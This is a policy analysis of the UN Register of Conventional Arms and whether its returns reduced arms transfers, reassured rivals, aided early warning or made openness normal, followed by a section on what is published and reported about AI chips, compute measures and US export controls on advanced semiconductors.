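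Publicity might have done more. After the invasion of Kuwait, journalists published lists of the firms that had supplied Iraq and what they had sold, and the embarrassment helped build support for the register. Official lists in, say, 1985 might have led British or French voters to object sooner. But the embarrassment came from seeing that an army that had just invaded a neighbor had Western weapons. In 1985 a minister could have replied that Iraq was holding back revolutionary Iran, and many people would have agreed. If one Western supplier had withdrawn anyway, Iraq could have turned to the Soviet Union or China, whose governments did not have to answer to voters.

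A register might therefore have led to an earlier argument about Iraq, and perhaps to Iraq losing a few contracts in Western Europe. But it probably would not have kept Iraq from having enough tanks to overrun Kuwait.

### Looking for a cancelled order

Wezeman concluded after ten years that the register had not contributed to a reduction in arms transfers. In assessing its practical results, he mentions no purchase or sale that a government cancelled or reduced because of a report submitted to the register.

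That is significant because Wezeman had worked with the returns since 1993 and credited the register with other achievements, such as new information on Chinese exports. It does not prove that no order was ever cancelled. Governments seldom announce decisions not to buy weapons, and the papers that would explain those decisions can stay secret for decades. A finance minister could have used a return showing that a neighbour had bought few weapons to argue against a new squadron of fighters, without anyone outside the cabinet hearing about it.

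The closest thing to a blocked sale is the Dutch refusal to license belt links for Egypt, but the Dutch objected partly to a missing return, not to anything a return had revealed.

Germany's return for 1992 is weak evidence that publication could make an exporter uncomfortable. The government added a note saying that most of its exports had gone to NATO allies and Scandinavia, and that the recent increase was temporary because it came from disposing of East German equipment. SIPRI thought the note might be a response to criticism at home. Germany evidently felt it had to justify its exports, but it promised only to keep to its existing policy, and it had already delivered the weapons.

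## Whether governments used the data to correct mistaken fears

The register could have reassured governments without changing what they bought. A defence ministry might learn from a neighbour's return that it had overestimated the neighbour's forces and worry less about an attack, yet still order the tanks it had planned to buy. This could happen only if someone in the ministry read the return and believed it.

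| Step | Example | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Malaysia reports importing six attack helicopters | Strong: anyone can open the UN's database |
| Reading | A neighbour's defence ministry looks up the entry | A few traces, mostly of governments reading for other reasons |
| Discussion | The neighbour asks Malaysia what the helicopters are for | Researchers say such talks happen in private, but the evidence is thin |
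| Changed belief | The neighbour lowers its estimate of the threat | No known example |

Wezeman and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's annual report on the register leaves out returns that miss the deadline, so diplomats may not have them in time for the General Assembly's yearly disarmament debates. The 2022 report did not include 43% of the returns on 2021 transfers that had arrived by August 2026.

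### What South East Asian officials told SIPRI

In 2023 SIPRI asked all 11 South East Asian states for their views on the register. Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore replied in October and November, on condition that SIPRI did not attribute any remark to a particular state or person.

Most of the remarks that Wezeman and colleagues report are about preparing a return. The UN usually sends its request in February, and the officials found the May deadline too soon because several agencies have to release figures, each on its own timetable. Staff who changed jobs took their knowledge of the process with them. The officials had liked a UN workshop in May 2023 but wanted training in much smaller groups, or even one to one. They also thought that reusing an Arms Trade Treaty report would save time, though none had yet done so.

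The officials said less about the register's value. SIPRI asked whether it was unfair that importers have to disclose more than states that build their own weapons. The officials agreed that the register was unbalanced, but they did not think this harmed its wider goal, and the imbalance had not affected their decisions about whether to report. Their answers mildly support the register, but do not show that anyone in the three governments had learned something reassuring from a neighbour's return. The paper gives no example of an official looking up such a return.

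SIPRI was mainly interested in the officials who write the returns, but intelligence analysts and defence planners would have been better placed to say whether anyone reads them. The project was also meant to encourage reporting and was funded by a trust fund that UNODA itself administers, so officials had little reason to tell SIPRI that reporting was pointless.

The three states that replied had also reported unusually often. They had sent an average of 21 returns for the 31 years from 1992 to 2022, while the eight that did not reply had sent an average of nine. Answers from three such states can show that a problem such as a tight deadline exists, but not how common it is. Because the remarks are anonymous, readers often can't tell whether all three governments held a view or only one did.

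The rest of the paper explains what neighbours could learn from returns. Malaysia's return for 2021, for example, listed six attack helicopters from the United States and 48 missiles from Norway. It gave the type of helicopter, which has known and fairly limited capabilities, but described the missiles only as "surface-to-surface". Wezeman and colleagues used other public sources to work out that they were probably Naval Strike Missiles, which have a long range and can hit ships or targets on land. A defence ministry could have done the same, but the paper has no evidence that one did.

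There is one possible sign that South East Asian governments were reading each other's returns. Starting with the returns for 1995, every government in the region that reported imports also described the weapons, though the UN does not require this. They may have copied one another, but the officials SIPRI spoke to did not know how the practice began, and no government in the region has explained it publicly.

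More recently, the 11 governments have had few returns from their neighbours to read. By November 2023 they had sent only seven of a possible 55 for 2018–22. The Philippines had sent none since its return for 2008, although SIPRI counts 36 tanks and five warships among its imports in 2019–23.

### Governments that did read returns

Elsewhere, some governments clearly did read other states' returns. China protested about American entries for Taiwan, so it must have read them. South Africa corrected its return after Cameroon reported a different number of aircraft. Iran's returns matched its suppliers' so exactly that Iranian officials had probably checked the suppliers' returns first. None of these cases shows a government becoming less afraid of a rival.

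In October 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, a delegation complained to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that others had used the register for purposes outside its scope, including to work out the parameters of arms embargoes. The delegation called the register a key tool for spotting destabilising accumulations of arms, but was sceptical about widening its scope because of these past uses. It gave no details. Still, its complaint is more convincing evidence that someone uses the returns than a claim from a government promoting the register would be.

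UNIDIR researchers Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026) write in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* that analysing official arms data should help to identify possible embargo violations. Such analysis may improve enforcement, but it gives governments a reason to report less if they have something to hide or distrust the investigators.

### The tanks declared for Kenya

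The best-known case of a return leading to action is Ukraine's sale of tanks and other arms to Kenya, some of which ended up in what is now South Sudan. Pirates seized a ship on that route in 2008, shortly after Ukraine sent its return, and journalists and arms specialists who worked with the UN then investigated.

Holtom and colleagues write that governments used Ukraine's report to the Register in confidential bilateral consultations. Because the report was public, it also allowed open debate about Kenya's role in the arms trade. Holtom and colleagues do not say which governments held the consultations or what resulted from them.

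In this case people read a return, discussed it and became more suspicious. The return named Kenya as the destination of tanks that were going to southern Sudan, so anyone who trusted it would have overestimated Kenya's tank force and missed the build-up there. Sudan's government had more reason than most to want to know where the tanks were going, because it had fought southern rebels in a long civil war that ended only in 2005.

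The pirates drew attention to the shipments, and without them Ukraine's entry might have stayed in the database as an ordinary sale to Kenya. Once investigators had other evidence, the entry was useful because it committed Ukraine to an official account that they could compare with what they found. The case is good evidence that returns can help the public hold governments to account, but much weaker evidence that they build confidence between rivals.

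### Confidential consultations

Supporters of the register often say that governments use returns in private talks, but some of these statements describe only possible uses. The 2025 expert group's list of benefits, which Giezendanner and colleagues reprint, includes consulting on arms transfers, and SIPRI argues that official data are a sound basis for discussions between states. Holtom and colleagues say that consultations do take place, usually in confidence, but Kenya is the only case they name. Holtom has advised several expert groups, so he may well have heard of others, but he is also close to the institution whose usefulness is in question.

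The talks may not be between rivals, either. The expert group's list includes trust between importing and exporting states, which are usually already on good terms. If Turkey asks the United States about a mismatch in their tank figures, the two governments may improve their records without making Greece feel any safer.

Governments have good reasons to keep such talks private. A government that asks about a rival's new missiles reveals what worries it, and perhaps what its intelligence service has missed. The rival may be willing to explain the purchase to a diplomat but not to its own voters. The public record would therefore look much the same whether such talks were common or rare.

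Suppose, for illustration, that governments had held 100 consultations about returns since 1993, and each independently had a 1% chance of becoming public. There would be a 74% chance that the public had heard of at most one. If each had a 5% chance, that figure would fall to about 4%. A single known case therefore tells us little if governments are very good at keeping these talks secret, but it suggests that there were far fewer than 100 if they are not, and nobody outside government knows how good they are at it.

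In its yearly letter, UNODA could ask governments whether they had raised another state's return with that state, and publish only the total. The UN would learn more without asking anyone to reveal what they discussed. In 2026, Giezendanner and colleagues recommended that the UN and others track how governments use the information they share and what effect it has, which suggests that the UN still has no good record of this.

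### Why an official figure might still matter

A rival often knows about a purchase before a government reports it to the Register. Wezeman and colleagues argue that official figures are still useful, because newspapers and other open sources are sometimes wrong and don't always give governments a good basis for talks.

A government can cite a neighbour's own return to ask about new weapons without revealing any intelligence. If an ambassador mentions 40 new tanks that satellites have photographed, the neighbour can deny that they exist or ask how the ambassador knows. If the neighbour's return lists the tanks, the ambassador can quote it, and the two can move on to what the tanks are for. China's anger over entries for Taiwan, which concerned arms sales that were already public, is evidence that governments treat an official listing differently from a news report.

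A government can also add details that outsiders would struggle to find. Germany's return for 2023 listed 20 assault rifles for Iraq, with a note that they were for UN missions there. Without the note, a reader would have assumed that Germany was arming Iraqi forces. This shipment was small, but a similar note could prevent a more serious misunderstanding about a large one. Giezendanner and colleagues found that seven states had given such details every year for their small arms transfers in 2020–2023, and several others had done so occasionally.

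But an official return can mislead too. Wezeman and colleagues report that Russia has never listed its exports to Algeria or Egypt, though other official Russian sources mention them. A Moroccan official who relied on Russia's returns would conclude that Algeria, Morocco's main rival, had bought no Russian weapons. Moroccan officials presumably know better, but if readers need other sources to tell which returns they can trust, the returns are unlikely to change their minds about much.

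Official figures might also help to counter false stories. *False Signals, Real Weapons?* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines how false information about conventional arms threatens arms control and security. If people wrongly believed for years that a country had a secret fleet of attack helicopters, matching returns from the country and its suppliers could help to correct that belief. But returns arrive too late to stop a rumour in a crisis.

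### No analyst at the UN

Governments mostly have to interpret the returns themselves, because no UN body routinely analyses them for signs of a dangerous build-up. UNODA only publishes them, and the expert group doesn't judge individual states' purchases.

According to Wezeman and colleagues, members of the League of Nations considered an early version of the idea behind the register in the 1920s, in which states would regularly submit data on their weapons and then discuss it. The UN adopted the reporting but did not set up a regular meeting at which governments question each other about their reports.

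Even simple questions about the data can need an analyst. Giezendanner and colleagues compared two UN sources on small arms exports in 2019–2024. In customs statistics, which record value and also cover parts and ammunition, the United States ranked first among the five largest exporters and Brazil fifth. By the number of weapons countries reported to the register, Brazil ranked first and the United States fourth. The rankings differ partly because they use different measures and partly because the United States had not reported to the register for 2024. Someone who saw only one ranking could easily misjudge who was arming whom.

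The UN does produce some analysis through UNIDIR, but this study covered the small arms trade as a whole, and UNIDIR has no authority to ask a government to explain a purchase. Large states can rely on their intelligence services to interpret the data, but small states, which might gain most from free official data, have the fewest people to do this work.

### Arms data as a warning of war

Early warning uses information about weapons to alert officials to a real danger in time to act, rather than to calm needless fears. Bata, Vecchioni and Hofmann (2025) conclude in *Pathways to Action* that conflict forecasters use data on arms flows "only sporadically". The paper summarises discussions that UNIDIR and three partner organisations held in 2024 with specialists in arms flows and conflict forecasting.

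UNIDIR has since repeated this judgement. The announcement of its June 2026 panel discussion, *Innovating for peace*, uses almost the same words, and its *Arms Flows and Early Warning Dashboard*, a guide to available data, describes the use of arms data as rare and uneven. These statements all come from one institute, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. But UNIDIR wants forecasters to use arms data, so it would probably have publicised a striking success if it knew of one.

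The data do have some regular users in Africa. Bata and colleagues describe two regional warning systems, ECOWARN in West Africa and CEWARN in eastern Africa, which rely on networks of local monitors as well as public sources. Register returns don't contain the indicators that the systems' analysts look at, such as the number of weapons seized, violence between farmers and herders, and the use of weapons in urban crime, or the local political context they use to interpret them.

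It also lacks much of what other forecasters want:

| What forecasters look for | What the register offers |
|---|---|
| Public sources | Every return is public |
| Regular, timely updates | One return a year, often late or missing |
| Figures by month and district | National totals for a whole year |
| Details of the weapon and its user | Optional |
| Weapons held by armed groups | Nothing |

The needs in the table vary by forecaster. People who write qualitative assessments mainly want context, while statistical models need many data points over time. Bata and colleagues add that some modellers will accept a new indicator only if it provides a signal missing from their existing data.

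Forecasters could test whether returns meet that standard. Bata and colleagues suggest testing arms data on a past period for which enough exists. For the register, researchers could build two models from data up to 2005, one with the returns and one without, and see which better predicted the wars of the following decade. The returns might improve the predictions even if the weapons did not cause the wars. Researchers have found that arms flows affect conflict in some circumstances, but not that more weapons always mean more conflict.

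UNIDIR's latest work is more hopeful but has less to do with the register. Khotcholava (2026), in *Unlocking the potential of weapons data to prevent conflict*, writes that efforts to prevent war have long overlooked the spread and build-up of illicit weapons, and that this is starting to change. In November the institute announced an online meeting on progress so far, *Strengthening the use of arms data for conflict early warning* (UNIDIR, 2026). Governments do not report illicit weapons to the register, so early warning could improve a great deal without the register contributing much.

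Using returns for early warning could discourage reporting. If one state reports 200 new tanks and its rival reports nothing, a warning system based on returns would flag the state that reported. Its government might then not report the following year.

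## Whether reporting was symbolic or made openness normal

New Zealand sent returns for each of the register's first ten years, although it had no hostile neighbour to study them. For a country like that, a return is mainly an easy way to show support for openness. Reporting that does this but gives rivals little new information is symbolic transparency. If most returns were of this kind, it is not surprising that they reassured so few rivals.

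The register could still have changed what governments expect of one another. If they now feel they ought to publish their arms deals, and feel awkward when they don't, openness has become a norm. Symbolic returns might even have helped create that norm, since a government that doesn't report stands out more when all its harmless neighbours do.

### Why evaluators reached different verdicts

In his review of the register's first ten years, Wezeman concluded that it had achieved few of its practical goals. He thought it had done worse than most of the other measures governments took after the Gulf War, which included the 1993 ban on chemical weapons and the European Union's code of conduct on arms exports. Yet he wrote that establishing a global norm of transparency, on a subject most countries still treated as top secret, "should not be underestimated".

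Paul Holtom and Anna Mensah took the opposite view in UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), writing that the register and the Arms Trade Treaty had not yet "clearly established the norm of public reporting". Both had advised that year's expert group, so they had little reason to belittle the register.

These verdicts are compatible because "norm" means something different in each. Wezeman's evidence was that nearly every government endorsed the principle of transparency. Holtom and Mensah asked whether governments published their figures, and by the end of August 2022 only 40 states had submitted a report on the previous year's transfers.

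Other favourable verdicts also depend on the standard used. Chalmers and Greene wrote in 1999 that the register had become an important confidence-building measure and was the only global regime of its kind, and that 143 states had taken part at least once. Wezeman nevertheless cited them among the independent researchers who thought it of limited value. These judgements can both be true if the register did little but no other measure did more. Twenty years later SIPRI called the register a "partial success" because most states had reported at least once. That standard is easy to meet because the number of states that have ever reported cannot fall. It rose from 143 to 175 while the number reporting each year fell sharply.

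The Belgian peace research institute GRIP credits the register with helping to make the sharing of information legitimate. In a GRIP paper, *The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, Seniora (2010) called the register an important instrument but said its relevance was suffering because governments could not agree to make small arms a full category.

Wezeman also set out what information an arms register would need for each of its possible goals. The table gives some of his ratings, and the last column shows what information states were asked to report to the register when he wrote.

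| Information | To prevent build-ups | To build confidence | To strengthen democracy | In the register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters' figures | Useful | Not needed | Useful | Requested |
| Importers' figures | Useful | Useful | Useful | Requested |
| Models of weapon | Needed | Needed | Useful | Optional |
| Weapons already held | Needed | Needed | Useful | Optional |
| Where forces are stationed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not requested |
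| Publication of the data | Not needed | Useful | Needed | Yes |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they explain much of the disagreement. Wezeman judged that the register left out or made optional most of the information that would reassure a rival, but that it published everything it received, which matters most to voters and parliaments. The register therefore looks worse when judged by whether it prevented build-ups than by whether it helped citizens learn what their governments were selling. The founding resolution did not include accountability to citizens among its goals.

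Some of the register's founders had a more modest goal. Hendrik Wagenmakers, a Dutch ambassador, helped develop the resolution and chaired both the 1992 technical panel and the 1994 expert group. In a speech for the register's tenth anniversary, which Wezeman quotes, he described its purpose as reducing dangerous misperceptions and promoting trust. A document on the 1997 expert group's assessment, published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, calls the register "relatively modest" and says it was not meant to curb the arms trade directly. By this standard, the register's failure is that no return is known to have reassured a rival, not that no orders were cancelled.

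### What insiders and opponents have said

UNODA, which runs the register, writes that "transparency builds trust" and that openness can encourage restraint, but it gives no example of either.

The expert groups' reports are not much stronger evidence. The groups work by consensus, so any member can block a conclusion it dislikes. The 2024–25 group, which Argentina chaired (United Nations, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025), agreed on a list of the register's benefits and on technical improvements, including the recommendation that states name the models they trade. Its agreement shows that governments with very different interests still want the register, but not that the listed benefits have occurred.

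Wezeman reports, based on conversations in June 2000 with some members of an earlier group, that most participants were critical of the register in their closed discussions. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it suggests that the public reports understated the members' criticism.

The Arab League, the register's harshest critic, said in one debate that the register in its current form had no reason to exist because it neither strengthened confidence nor gave early warning, according to a United Nations summary. The League was hardly neutral, since most of its own members do not report to the register, which is one reason it gives so little warning about the Middle East.

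### More votes than returns

In December 1991, 150 of the UN's 166 members voted for the register. In December 2025 the General Assembly again supported it by 150 votes to none, with 25 abstentions, but the UN by then had 193 members, so the share voting in favor had fallen from 90% to 78%.

That is still far more support than the returns show. Only 75 states reported in 2025, so at least half of the 150 that voted for the register that December had sent it nothing that year. The gap is long-standing. In 1993, when enthusiasm should have been at its height, 82 states reported.

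A government can vote for the register without doing the work of filing a return or risking what it might reveal. Egypt had already stopped reporting when it addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 1997. According to the United Nations record, it told the committee that its wish for the register to include weapons of mass destruction did not "in any way diminish" its support.

Russia is a less clear-cut example. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation complained in October 2025 that others had misused the register, but in the same speech called it one of the key mechanisms for transparency. Russia's report for 2024 was still missing earlier that month, but it had a long record of reporting before that, so its support had not always been limited to words.

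The abstentions make it harder to argue that the register was purely symbolic, because some governments clearly think the vote matters enough to abstain. In 1995, one delegation explained its abstention by pointing to Israel's weapons of mass destruction and the lack of openness about them, according to the United Nations record. In 2013, another complained that the register should have been a first step towards transparency in all weapons, especially nuclear ones, and that the latest resolution merely "recalled" the original promise, according to the record of that debate.

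These critics were asking for more openness, at least from other states. This may reflect a norm, since even governments that dislike the register rarely defend secrecy. It could also be a convenient excuse for not reporting, because nobody expects Israel to declare nuclear warheads on a UN form. One way to tell is to check whether the objectors publish arms data outside the register, where their objection does not apply. Most Arab League members could have released figures on their own tanks and aircraft in some other form, but in 2003 Wezeman listed such public reports for only one of them, Kuwait.

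According to SIPRI, governments widely agree that exchanging military information can prevent exaggerated fears and miscalculation, but in many countries defence remains closed even where most other parts of government are open.

### How much the returns added

Critics argue that the register is redundant because the states that reported were already open, most faced no serious rival, and readers could find the same facts elsewhere. Wezeman supports all three points. He found that most of the data was already available from other sources, often in more detail, and that many reporting states were in regions where governments had accepted transparency before 1992.

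Participation by region fits this argument, but only partly. A fact sheet from the US State Department gives these figures for 2003, when participation was near its peak:

| UN regional group | States that reported | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Western Europe and others | 27 | 29 | 93% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 33 | 73% |
| Asia | 31 | 53 | 58% |
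| Africa | 16 | 53 | 30% |

Nearly all members of the two mainly European groups reported. But 71 of the 120 UN members that reported that year belonged to the other three groups, so reporting was not just a European practice. Holtom and colleagues found that most returns in those years were nil returns, so many of those 71 probably had nothing to declare.

A table in Wezeman's paper allows a closer test because it lists how many returns each state sent for 1992–2001 and whether that state also published other reports about its arms.

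Of the 15 countries then in the European Union, 14 had reported for all ten years, and Luxembourg had missed only one year. All 15 also published other reports and took part in a more detailed exchange of military information among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In the OSCE exchange, states report the weapons they have acquired and removed from service, and the resulting totals. The argument about redundancy is right about these states, because a French official would have learned almost nothing from Germany's report to the Register.

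It is weaker elsewhere. Outside Europe and Turkey, 22 states reported for all ten years. Fourteen of them also published other reports, and Wezeman was unsure whether three more did. He found no other public reports from the remaining five: Cuba, Indonesia, Mongolia, Pakistan and Peru.

Cuba and Mongolia seem to have had little to declare. But Pakistan and Peru reported real transfers and described the weapons, even though the register did not require descriptions. Pakistan had a rival in India, and Peru fought a border war with Ecuador in 1995. The Pakistani and Peruvian returns were the main official figures available outside either government, so they were more than symbolic.

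Two cases out of 22 are not many, but the comparison may understate the register's effect. Wezeman recorded which states published other reports by 2003, but not when they started. Some of the 14 may have begun publishing because the register had made it easier to do so.

The register made some information public for the first time. Wezeman mentions exports by China and several Eastern European countries, and imports by Angola, which other sources had covered poorly. UNIDIR reports that all of the top 20 exporters of 2012–2021 had published data on their exports through the register or the treaty, whereas only a handful had made such data public 30 years earlier.

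Returns also became more complete in at least one important case. Until 2002 the United States did not report most of the weapons it leased or lent to other countries, because it still legally owned them. According to Wezeman, most of the warships it transferred had therefore been missing from the register.

The register's returns were not public at first. In 1993 Wezeman was one of the first people outside the UN and its national delegations to see them, and UN staff let him take notes but not photocopies. Soon afterwards the UN decided to open the data to everyone, for reasons he could not establish. Finland and Sweden went further in that first year and sent the UN the data on the deployment of their forces that they already exchanged with other European governments. This gave their neighbours no new information, but it let the rest of the world read the data too.

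### Agreements that borrowed from the register

If the register made openness normal, other agreements would probably have copied it. SIPRI's *Transparency in arms procurement* (2020) names two regional arrangements in which states, as with the register, report their acquisitions of major arms to build confidence: the exchanges within the OSCE and an inter-American convention. The Arms Trade Treaty is a third agreement that may have copied the register.

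The OSCE offers the weakest evidence that the register made openness normal. Wezeman points out that OSCE members already had a system for reporting on and checking many conventional weapons when the UN set up the register. They later added an exchange on arms transfers that uses the register's categories, so they didn't have to invent their own. But European arms control had inspired the register, and European governments would have gone on exchanging data without it.

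The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions is better evidence. The Organization of American States adopted it in 1999, and it covers the same weapons as the register. It also corrects three of the register's weaknesses:

| | UN register | Inter-American convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Binding on its parties |
| Home-built weapons | Optional | Included |
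| Timing | Up to 17 months after delivery | Also within 90 days of a weapon entering service |

The register's founding resolution had asked states to cooperate on openness within their regions, and most countries in the Americas already reported to the register fairly regularly. This suggests that they used the register as a starting point for the convention. But the region had few wars between states, so disclosure carried little danger. By June 2003 only eight of the organisation's 34 members had ratified the convention. Colombia and Venezuela, which had hardly ever reported to the register, had signed but not ratified it. The convention therefore did little at first to bring in the states that had stayed out of the register.

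Its parties also chose not to publish the information at first, although UNIDIR wrote in 2022 that the organisation was by then making it public. A private exchange may reassure governments just as well, but it does not help establish the public reporting that Holtom and Mensah had in mind.

The Arms Trade Treaty draws most clearly on the register. Its categories have almost the same titles, as UNIDIR notes, and it lets states send the same information to both. Article 5 refers to the register directly, forbidding parties to define the first seven categories more narrowly than the register did when the treaty took effect. A list that diplomats drew up in 1991 for a voluntary form became a legal minimum for 116 states by the end of 2024, according to UNODA's yearbook.

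The treaty might still have been adopted without the register. Its main purpose is to stop exports that would contribute to atrocities and other serious abuses, and its supporters wanted it for reasons that had little to do with confidence between rivals. Without the register, negotiators could have adapted the definitions in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as the register's drafters had. But they might have found it harder to agree on annual reporting if most governments had never done it. The register probably affected the treaty's form and reporting rules more than its chances of being adopted.

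Some regions did not copy the register. No equivalent appeared in the Middle East. Members of the Association of South-East Asian Nations discussed a regional register several times, but Wezeman found that by 2003 the only result was a series of defence white papers describing general policy. West African states agreed in 1998 to exchange data as part of a moratorium on small arms, the weapons that worried them most. Because the moratorium banned new acquisitions, the exchange did little more than announce exceptions, and some governments broke the ban. In 2001 UN investigators reported that small arms delivered to Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire had gone on to rebels in Liberia.

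The register's influence was greatest where states already trusted one another or risked little by disclosing their purchases. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security predicts this pattern. If openness had become a norm independently of these conditions, reporting should have spread more evenly.

### Whether openness would have spread anyway

Many governments were becoming more open in the 1990s, including in areas outside the register's scope. Reports to the UN on military spending rose from fewer than 30 a year in the early 1990s to 68 in 2002. That reporting scheme is older than the register, but both gained participants in the same decade. The end of the Cold War, new democracies in Eastern Europe and demands from parliaments could account for much of the increase in each.

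National reports on arms exports follow a similar pattern. Bromley and Holtom, two SIPRI researchers, counted 34 states that had published at least one such report between 1990 and January 2011. Governments write these reports largely for their own parliaments and public, and they often have stronger reasons than a request from the UN. EU members, for example, have to report to one another.

The register is more likely to have caused openness where governments faced no domestic pressure to report. Voters in China could not demand figures on arms exports, and Beijing belonged to no regional exchange that required them. The register gave it a reason to publish some, but China put other concerns first when it stopped reporting for nine years over Taiwan.

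Wezeman makes the related but harder-to-test claim that the register strengthened debates about transparency in countries that had barely debated it before. He names no country, so the claim rests on his experience of the subject. It is plausible, because officials who want to release figures can point to a UN request that their own government voted for.

### Whether a norm can survive fewer returns

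The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, published data on arms transfers from 1925 to 1938. The League stopped publishing as Europe moved towards war, and governments did not set up another global system for more than 50 years. Reporting can last for over a decade and still end when states become more afraid of one another.

The fall in returns after 2001 did not follow that pattern, because it came mostly from states with nothing to declare, while large exporters kept reporting. In 2009–10, openness was growing through national export reports but shrinking in the register. Bromley and Holtom found that only 72 states sent the register a return for 2009, continuing a downward trend, yet 30 of the 34 states with national export reports had published one since 2008.

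This suggests that big exporters now routinely publish what they sell, in one place or another, while importers and states with nothing to report file returns less regularly. Reporting home-built weapons has not become routine. Only four states included them in their returns on 2021, according to UNIDIR.

The better test of a norm is what happens when a state breaks it, and governments enforce reporting so weakly that it is a norm only in a limited sense. Some governments do act as though reporting matters. The United Nations transcript of the October 2025 debate shows Singapore telling the committee that it had reported regularly since 1993, presumably because it saw some credit in doing so. China gave a reason for stopping, and Arab governments have given one for not taking part. But a smaller state that stops reporting seldom has to explain itself, and large buyers have gone years without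 reporting and still found sellers.

Supporters hoped that a legal duty to report would strengthen reporting. IPS's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014), published a few months before the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) took effect, said that UN officials and civil society experts expected more and better reports on the arms trade. But seven years later, returns to the register fell to their lowest level. The treaty has since become one of the register's main supports. According to ATT Secretariat figures, up to 57% of the register's returns covering 2025 could come from treaty reports that governments let the UN reuse.

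That makes the register's recovery less secure than it looks from the totals. If treaty reporting declines, returns to the register could fall too. The UN's scheme for reporting military spending has no such support, and UNODA received 57 reports under it in 2024, down from 63 the year before.

The European Union called in August 2026 for more reporting under the treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). It backed an informal "sounding board" where governments could discuss their difficulties in confidence, and suggested that states in a region might report at the same time. If a government does not want to disclose its purchases while its neighbour stays silent, training and simpler forms cannot solve the problem, but simultaneous reporting could help as long as the neighbour is in the group.

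## What is already known and disclosed about AI hardware

Companies train and run advanced AI on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the industry. America's Nvidia sells the most, while Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own. Owners install the chips in data centres. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI.

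Computing capacity, or "compute", is the number of operations that a set of chips can perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, measures it in H100-equivalents. This unit compares each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from peak speed.

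Import figures depend heavily on whether they count chips or computing capacity. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with US export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those imports at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so China had received roughly 1.5 million chips. Counting each one as an H100 would have overestimated the capacity almost sevenfold.

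### What companies and governments publish

Nothing like the register exists for AI hardware, and the nearest voluntary scheme is for companies rather than states. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began publishing AI developers' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct. The first answers came from 20 organisations, more than half of them Japanese or American and none Chinese. The questions cover subjects such as managing risks, securing models and labelling AI-made content, so a company can answer them all without revealing how many chips it has or where they are.

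Chip companies give investors more useful figures, though they do not consistently disclose exact sales. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's statements the most informative, as they include totals for its two main recent generations of chips. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's chips, which rest on indirect evidence.

Company accounts don't reliably show where the chips are. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore were worth less than 2% of revenue, because many customers handle their invoices there. Nvidia's direct customer may also be a server manufacturer that sells the finished machine to someone else.

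Governments also publish some data in their ordinary customs statistics. Tom's Hardware reported from Taiwanese trade figures that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. The jump raised suspicions of smuggling, but Malaysia was also becoming a hub for legitimate data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before a planned US rule took effect.

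Both sides of a trade publish customs figures monthly, so the figures are faster than returns to the register and just as easy to compare. But their product codes cover all kinds of processors and computers, and World Trade Atlas warns that the codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

### What governments require companies to report

Export controls produce more detailed information, though mostly for the government that runs them. On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to certain data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is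 in one of those places.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

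The capacity can be in one data centre or in several linked to work as one. Data centres that were already selling this much to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also tells data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

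Direct sales to China generate similar paperwork. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would deny export licenses for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The eligible chips include Nvidia's H200. Applicants must certify that US buyers have enough supply, that an outside laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, and that the applicant has safeguards on customers and remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

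These records leave out a lot, such as the chips China makes for itself. They also contain less information about chips that were already abroad. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the Bureau's May 2026 guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice". The November rule will bring some of that hardware into the licensing system, but only where it serves enough Chinese or other restricted customers.

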